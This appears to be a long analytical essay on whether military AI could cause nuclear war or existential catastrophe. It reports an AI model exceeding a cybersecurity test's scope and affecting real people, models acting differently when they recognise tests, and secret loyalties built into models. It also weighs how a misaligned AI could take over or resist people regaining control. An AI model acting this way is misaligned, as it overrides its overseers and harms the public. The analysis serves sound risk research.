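Autonomous weapons could help to start a nuclear war even if the nuclear forces used no AI. For example, two navies might each program their drones to answer every shot with two. If one drone mistook a fishing boat for an attacker and fired once, and a rival drone replied, the drones would be firing 1,024 shots at a time by the tenth reply. At 30 seconds per reply, that would take five minutes, probably too little time for the two presidents to speak. Real drones would run out of ammunition first, and no navy is known to use such a crude rule. But two rules that each look sensible can still work badly together, and rivals do not test their weapons against each other in peacetime.

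In a similar case on 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent. Most of them recovered within the hour. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a battle between two countries.

People have also opened fire without their leaders' permission. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without orders from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy held back the retaliation his commanders had planned, and the crisis began to ease the next day. For a clash between drones to become a nuclear war, leaders would have to abandon this restraint repeatedly, by treating the first shots as deliberate, continuing to widen the war, and finally deciding that using nuclear weapons was better than losing.

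Uncrewed weapons can make restraint easier, because nobody dies when one is shot down. When Iran destroyed a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate.

The danger is greater when conventional weapons hit nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones to attack Russian airfields that held nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. That is some evidence that real leaders are less likely to use nuclear weapons than the models in Payne's games were. An attack that threatened most of Russia's nuclear forces at once would test leaders' restraint much more.

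### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines or on lorries so that they can strike back after a surprise attack. A leader who is confident that these missiles would survive has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

AI could weaken a government's confidence that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, because it could search satellite images and underwater sounds for signs of them that people would miss. China's army, for example, has asked suppliers for software that detects submarines. Even if such software worked poorly, a government afraid of it might prepare to launch on warning, let more officers order a launch, or build more missiles, which would alarm its rivals.

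Finding every missile is very hard. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and investigators could not later confirm that the strikes had destroyed any of them. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but an attacker would need near-perfect results. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6 per cent. Against only ten launchers, the chance would be about 60 per cent. Better sensors are therefore a greater threat to a country with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, than to Russia or the United States.

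That calculation assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. If AI found a flaw that revealed them all at once, such as a shared radio signal, even a large force could be in danger. To guard against this, countries move their missiles around, use decoys and keep several kinds of nuclear forces. An attacker could expect to escape retaliation only if all of these precautions failed or seemed to have failed.

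### How AI could reduce the risk

Better software could also make nuclear war less likely. Agahi writes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. If a president had six minutes to decide, saving two minutes of processing would give them a third more time to think. Software could also flag reasons for doubt, such as a satellite detecting missiles that radars had not. Human error caused the false alarm of 1979, and software might have caught the mistake sooner.

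Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help leaders understand how a crisis might escalate, but insists that they cannot hand a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons. For instance, a model could suggest an explanation for an enemy's move that frightened officials had overlooked. Given the war game results, leaders would be unwise to rely on a model for this without also asking people who disagree with it.

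Yarynich thought that even Perimeter could make leaders more cautious. If they knew that retaliation would follow whether or not they survived, they could wait to see whether a warning was real. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the system not malfunctioning after somebody switches it on in a crisis. Governments may also automate to make their threats more credible. Payne cites experiments suggesting that people find a nuclear threat more believable when an automated system backs it, because the side making the threat has less control over it.

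In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. The opportunities seem greatest for tools that check alarms and show people where the evidence conflicts. They are smaller if a military uses the time it saves to plan strikes faster, because its rivals would then feel they had to hurry too.

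Outsiders cannot tell which of these uses governments are choosing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to look for ways AI could lead it to use a nuclear weapon by mistake or without authorization. A government could conduct such a review in secret and without waiting for its rivals, which makes a review more practical than a treaty that needs inspections.

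### Statements and laws on launch decisions

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The American and Chinese statement was valuable because the two governments agree on so little about nuclear weapons, but it was not a treaty, and Russia did not join it. It provided for no inspections and did not mention AI that warns or advises leaders.

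The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Under the principle alone, a person who has three minutes to decide and sees only an AI system's conclusion is still formally in control.

The US Congress has considered several versions of a rule on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2024 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions (Congressional Record, 2024). The word "informing" would have extended the rule beyond the launch to warnings and advice. The defence act that became law that December set a weaker policy, under which AI should not compromise the principle that a launch requires deliberate human action.

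The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the fiscal 2027 act would go further in one respect by barring AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but Arms Control Today points out that the ban does not cover nuclear targeting. AI could therefore still help choose which cities or bases a missile would hit. It could also shape the list of options a president sees, as Maven does for officers choosing conventional targets.

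A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would close part of that gap. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch. It would also require a senior official's approval for the same uses, which would serve no purpose while the ban applied. Neither text would keep AI out of early warning, and completely banning its use there could do harm if the software could catch false alarms. In early December it was not yet clear whether the launch ban had survived in the final defence bill.

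In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated American counterpart to Perimeter because they feared that new missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. No government admits to wanting AI to make launch decisions, but a legal ban would make it harder for a future government to build such a system in secret or in a hurry.

### Catastrophic or existential

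The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, most of them Russian or American. A war between those two countries could kill tens of millions of people within hours through blast, fire and radiation. Many more might starve afterwards, because soot from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a full-scale war between Russia and the United States.

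That estimate depends on how much of each city burns and how high the soot rises. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot reached the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had found. The number of deaths would also depend on whether countries kept trading food and how quickly farmers changed their crops. The immediate deaths alone would be on a scale few wars have matched.

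It is much less clear that a nuclear war would be an existential disaster. If five billion people died, about three billion would survive, many of them in the southern hemisphere, far from the likely targets. Even if 99 per cent of humanity died, about 80 million people would remain. Optimists think that this many survivors, with books, tools and farmland, would eventually rebuild. Pessimists worry that they might not, because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal and oil, and because disease or further wars could follow.

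In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and forecasters with strong track records about nuclear risks up to 2100. The typical expert gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, but only a 0.55 per cent chance that they would cause human extinction. The forecasters' figures were 4 per cent and 0.07 per cent. Both groups therefore thought that humanity would very probably survive even a catastrophic nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century.

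## Whether weapons under AI control could lead to existential catastrophe

A nuclear war that AI helped to start would probably leave survivors able to rebuild, although *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) calls the use of AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk. There are three other arguments that armed AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects: a misaligned AI could take over, a few people could seize power with forces that need hardly any soldiers, or somebody could use cheap drones to kill on an enormous scale.

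Each argument works only if all its premises are true. If each of four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the chance is 6 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is 1 in 10,000. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree far more about the conclusion.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

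1. Capable AI systems gain wide authority over weapons.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend.
3. People cannot regain control.
4. The harm is permanent.

No weapon known to be in service has authority close to that described in premise 1. The Harpy, Patriot and Molniya cannot choose a new objective or command other units, and they depend on people for supplies and repairs.

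General-purpose models could supply some of the missing abilities, such as planning, and the Pentagon is seeking software to coordinate many drones. Someone would still have to connect these systems and let them act without human approval across much of an army, not just in one group of drones.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason to doubt that anyone would put an unreliable AI system in control of weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations hand important decisions to a system only after it has done well on less important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it could endanger people on a large scale.

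That describes most businesses well, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. An article in Lawfare argues in response that the armed forces are not adopting AI as gradually as companies are, and cites the reported use of Claude at the start of the war with Iran. An army cannot practise a war against a major power on a small scale first. A commander who is losing may also give AI systems authority that he would have refused them in peacetime. The US Army told Patriot crews to avoid automatic mode in 1984 but came to rely on it in 1991.

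But Patriot's automatic mode covered only one weapon with one job. Under wartime pressure, militaries could plausibly give AI authority over many such weapons, one at a time. Giving it authority over a whole army is a much bigger step, and generals have a selfish reason to resist it because they would lose power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the question of weapons hardly matters, because an AI far more capable than people would not need anyone to give it an army. They compare humanity to a beginner playing the best chess program, who can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute, proposes preventing such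 an AI from being built for now by halting dangerous advances while letting people keep today's safer applications.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the argument does not need premise 1. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises accounts of this kind, including an earlier one by Yudkowsky, as mostly vague and reasoned from first principles. The criticism is fair, but it does not refute these accounts, because nobody can describe in detail what a much more capable opponent would do.

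An AI would need less capability to hold power if a government had already put it in charge of weapons, communications and supplies, just as a mediocre chess player can beat a master who starts without a queen. Such an AI might keep power that it could never have gained from nothing.

Military authority therefore matters most for AI of intermediate capability, because a weaker system could not run an army and a much stronger one might be able to take over without one. Nobody knows how wide this range is or how long AI will stay in it. If AI gets through it in two years while armies take ten to hand over authority, keeping AI out of weapons would make little difference to the risk of a takeover, but it could make a large difference if progress slows.

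There is already evidence that advanced models sometimes do things their users did not intend (premise 2). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. But a model that takes a forbidden step to finish an assigned task may have no lasting aim of its own. A takeover would require a system to keep pursuing an unintended goal while people tried to stop it.

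Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour unnoticed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models of July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

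Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

Limited capability will reassure people less as models improve, and AI that automates AI research could speed up that improvement. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines such AI with much more access to Anthropic's data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

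Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, using AI to help detect it.

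A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report and says it may happen more often than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests show anything more than that training taught the models to do well on them. Research may eventually settle the question, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope, but armies are already buying the models.

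There is even less evidence from inside the armed forces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but there is no public equivalent for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic cannot see how officials use its models on those networks, so the people who know a model best might learn late that it had begun to behave strangely.

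Even a badly misaligned system with an army would have trouble keeping it (premise 3). Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, or roughly 12,300 a day. If used at that rate, the 340,000 drones that the US Army has been buying would last four weeks. To keep fighting, the system would need factories, electricity, transport and the people who run them. Other units and countries would also have weapons it did not control.

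*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that people can contain physical weapons in ways that don't work on software that copies itself across networks. If so, in a system that used both drones and such software, the drones would be easier to defeat than the software, which would not depend on anyone having bought drones.

This optimism could be wrong for two reasons. People may keep supplying a force without realising that they have lost control of it. They may also have nothing to fall back on if an army has replaced its older systems with a single one. Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that its own defences would mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment nobody knew about, though it was assessing a company, not an army.

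Narayanan and Kapoor expect several layers of protection, from financial controls to safety regulation, to hold even if a model is misaligned. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough. Much of this disagreement is about how capable the AI will be, since a check that works on a system slightly cleverer than its supervisors may fail on a much cleverer one. People would very probably regain control of weapons from AI close to today's level, because the world's weapons belong to many rival governments and run on unrelated software. That protection would shrink if most of those weapons came to depend on a few models.

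For the harm to be permanent (premise 4), people would have to die out or lose control for good. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The researchers concluded that people are too numerous and widely spread for a nuclear war to kill them all. They could not rule out extinction by the other two means, but thought either would be extremely hard to bring about.

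According to Vermeer, an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to intend that outcome, control the necessary physical systems, get enough help from people who did not understand what was happening, and be able to survive with nobody left to maintain it. The last condition is especially hard for an AI with an army to meet, because if it killed the staff of the power stations, it would soon lose its own electricity.

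*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory to a RAND study, argues that extinction would not have to come quickly, because people who had lost control to an AI would probably never regain it. Permanent loss of control also counts as an existential catastrophe, so an AI takeover could be one without meeting the RAND study's conditions for extinction.

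But the reply holds only if people lose control completely. If people kept their independence in even one large country, they might win back the rest, as governments in exile have done after ordinary conquests. Anyone who accepts that people everywhere could lose control indefinitely has already accepted nearly all of the conclusion, so most of the dispute should be about premise 3.

### Seizure of power by a few people

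In the second argument, the AI does exactly what its operators want. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

1. AI lets an armed force operate with very few people.
2. A small group gains control of that force.
3. Nobody else can stop the group.
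4. Its rule becomes worldwide and permanent.

Seizing a country by force has so far required many people to obey orders, and some of them refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to remove the lawmakers, who voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers who were slow to carry out their orders.

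A leader can replace a few officers who refuse orders, but not most of an army. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but his superiors replaced him, and other units killed hundreds or perhaps thousands of people.

Smaller forces also make it easier to keep an illegal plan secret. If each person who knew of the plan had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, a plan known to 100,000 people would almost certainly come out. The chance of exposure would be 86 per cent with 2,000 people and 18 per cent with 200. These figures are invented, and plotters would choose people less likely to talk, but the example shows how much the risk of exposure depends on the number of people who know.

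Drone forces still need many people. Ukraine relies on large numbers of pilots, technicians and drivers, and the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would create careers for thousands of specialists. Software that lets one person run ten drones would reduce the number of pilots, but people would still have to move, arm and repair the drones. Mechanics can also refuse orders. But unlike a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, who can see the people in it, a mechanic loading a lorry may not know where the drones are going.

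Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group gain control (premise 2). A government could openly make its AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust. Or a few people, perhaps the heads of an AI company, could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

Developers could reduce the danger by training general-purpose models to refuse orders such as attacking a parliament. Threats might work less well on such a model than on a young conscript. The training would also have to cover harmful orders that look harmless on their own, which a model can lack the context to recognise. A small attack drone cannot make such judgements, because its software only recognises vehicles or people and has no information about who sent it or why.

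NSPM-11 moves American policy towards more obedient models and relies on the chain of command to prevent unlawful use. That safeguard works against a rogue colonel, whose superiors can stop him, but much less well if the person breaking the law is at the top of the chain.

Giving the supplier a veto would not solve the problem either, since company executives are also a small group whom nobody elected. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would rather spread control, and recommend rules against helping with coups, independent checks for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several institutions instead of one. Congress, the courts and the military services might then each be able to notice that something was wrong.

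A group with an automated army would still face other armed units, the police and foreign governments (premise 3). It would also depend on millions of workers who could strike. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in 1920, a general strike left them unable to run the country, and their leaders gave up within days. AI could make strikes less effective by doing more of the work. A government that needed neither soldiers nor taxpayers would have little reason to bargain with its people, though no country is close to that yet.

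Even a successful coup would usually fall far short of existential catastrophe, because dictators die, their allies fight over the succession, and other countries remain outside their control. For premise 4 to hold, the new rulers would have to dominate the world and then keep outsiders and successors from ever changing course. An unmatched lead in AI might let them dominate the world, and AI systems that kept enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died might prevent any later change. Both are possible, but both would take far more than an army of drones.

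A coup could also lead to the first kind of disaster. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, an online version of the paper, suggests that plotters would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it. This seems right, because the officers and officials who might notice a misaligned system might also expose the coup.

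### Mass killing with cheap drones

The third argument needs neither misaligned AI nor a plot against the government, only somebody willing to kill a vast number of people.

1. Somebody can make enough armed drones to kill on a vast scale.
2. The drones can reach people and find them.
3. Defences fail.
4. The killing ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) focuses on premise 1, examining what such drones would cost and how many industry could supply. It counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. That threshold is low compared with the death toll of a nuclear war that killed a hundred million.

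The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has estimated the cost of a mass drone attack. He assumes that a small anti-personnel drone could cost $100, that half of the drones would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then cost $40 million. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million and could kill far more people. Drones would therefore probably be a worse buy for a state that already had nuclear weapons. They would appeal instead to a state without nuclear weapons, because factories can make drones without uranium or other tightly controlled materials.

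Experience in Ukraine suggests that $40 million is much too low. Small attack drones there cost just under $600, and Ukraine recorded about 18 successful strikes for every 100 drones it planned to buy in 2025. At those rates, a million successful strikes would take about 5.6 million drones and cost about $6.7 billion, including Aguirre's allowance for delivery. Under his assumptions, a million casualties would cost $400 million. The comparison is rough, because soldiers at the front have jammers and shelter that most civilians lack, and a single strike may kill nobody or several people.

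Maas and colleagues thought supply would be a serious limit. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024, about 750 times that number. Maas and colleagues had warned that a war between well-matched states could change production quickly, as the war in Ukraine has. A large state could now make enough drones for a catastrophe by their definition.

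An attacker who had made the drones would still need large numbers of people to transport and launch them near every place they wanted to hit, because most of these drones fly a short distance once. Nearly all still rely on a person to pick the target, and people indoors are much harder to find than a lorry on a road. The United Nations' human rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, a terrible toll but small relative to the number of drones flown. Most of those drones were used against soldiers and equipment, so a force that set out to kill civilians would kill many more.

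Defences would also improve during a long campaign (premise 3), so even if a city was unprepared for the first attack, it would be prepared by the hundredth. Walls, nets and interceptors work against drones that need no radio link, although jamming may not, and a defender could attack the factories and launch sites. Maas and colleagues quote Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, as saying that a swarm could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though probably not as much as most modern nuclear weapons. Those bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. Maas and colleagues also doubt that terrorists could organise killing on a global scale or keep the preparations secret.

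Causing human extinction with drones would mean killing eight billion people. On Aguirre's generous assumptions, an attacker would need 16 billion drones, which would cost $3.2 trillion with delivery, more than the world's military spending in 2024. Supplying them at the rate Ukraine planned to buy drones in 2025 would take more than 3,500 years. The attacker would also have to reach every inhabited island and mountain valley while the survivors fought back.

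Alexey Turchin, a global risk researcher cited by Maas and colleagues, thinks drone swarms would become a catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind, armies accepted swarms as a strategic weapon, and more advanced AI arrived late. Even then, he considers an existential catastrophe unlikely, though swarms could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

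Mass killing has also never required advanced weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. But that genocide needed many willing participants, and one carried out with autonomous drones might not. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the dangers that researchers have studied too little. Drones that choose their own targets could let a government commit such crimes even if its own soldiers refused to, and this is a more plausible danger than a swarm that kills everybody.

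### Estimates of extinction risk

Published estimates of the risk from AI do not separate out the part that involves weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the typical AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38 per cent. Each figure is more than five times the same group's estimate for nuclear weapons. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the typical answer was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

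Much of the risk in these estimates may come from AI that gains power without an army. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 3.0 per cent if armies keep AI away from weapons and 3.5 per cent if they do not. Military AI would then add half a percentage point, but a journalist could report the whole 3.5 per cent as the danger from "killer robots". The RAND study does not help measure this added risk, because it examined whether AI could cause extinction and did not estimate how likely that was.

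Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using such percentages for misalignment at all, because the percentages reflect ignorance about how AI works rather than measured chances. That is a good reason not to multiply them by eight billion lives and call the result a forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore them, since governments have to decide what to buy before better numbers are available.

### What defence spending adds

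Different kinds of defence spending affect the three dangers differently, sometimes in opposite directions. The table's entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Spending or policy | Takeover by misaligned AI | Seizure of power | Mass killing by drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drones in bulk | Little effect unless one system commands them | Raises the risk if few people control them | Raises the risk |
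| Software that coordinates many weapons | Raises the risk | Raises the risk | Raises the risk |
| Data centres and AI research | Raises the risk slightly | Raises the risk slightly | Little effect |
| Contracts that remove suppliers' limits | Mixed | Raises the risk | Little effect |
| Testing and research on controllability | Lowers the risk | Mixed | Little effect |
| Defence against drones | Little effect | Mixed | Lowers the risk |

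Coordinating software poses the greatest existential risk, although the Pentagon requested only $4.5 billion for it, about a quarter of its request for the vehicles. A single misaligned system cannot control a million drones that have separate pilots, and anyone plotting to misuse the drones would need the pilots' cooperation. Connecting the drones to one command network removes both obstacles. Armies are unlikely to give up such a network because of its military value, but they could require separate human approval before the software commands more than a set number of weapons.

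Military spending probably does little to make general-purpose models more capable, since private investors already pay for most of that work. The $46 billion request for data centres would be the main exception if Congress funded it. Military spending could have a larger effect by contributing to a race with China that leaves each side less time for testing, although commercial rivalry would continue without it.

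Anthropic refused to drop two limits. The limit on lethal autonomous warfare is relevant to the risk of AI takeover, and the limit on mass surveillance is relevant to the risk of coups, because surveillance would help anyone trying to suppress opposition. But NSPM-11 also requires agencies to be able to monitor and correct their AI systems. If they actually gain that ability, a misaligned model will be easier to stop.

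Spending on reliability raises a similar difficulty. Better tests can find a model that pursues the wrong goal, and cutting the Pentagon's testing office would make such a model harder to find. Research on steerability can also help people keep control. But someone planning a coup would also want a completely reliable and obedient force, and good test results may persuade commanders to give AI more authority. Research on control therefore needs to cover who may give the orders as well as whether the machines follow them.

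Some spending would reduce the risks of both takeover and a coup. The Army, Navy and Air Force could buy their control software from different suppliers and give different people the power to shut it down, so that no single fault or small group could affect all three. That would cost more, and their drones would work together less well. The Pentagon is instead putting most of its drone programmes under one manager and looking for software that runs on as many kinds of drone as possible.
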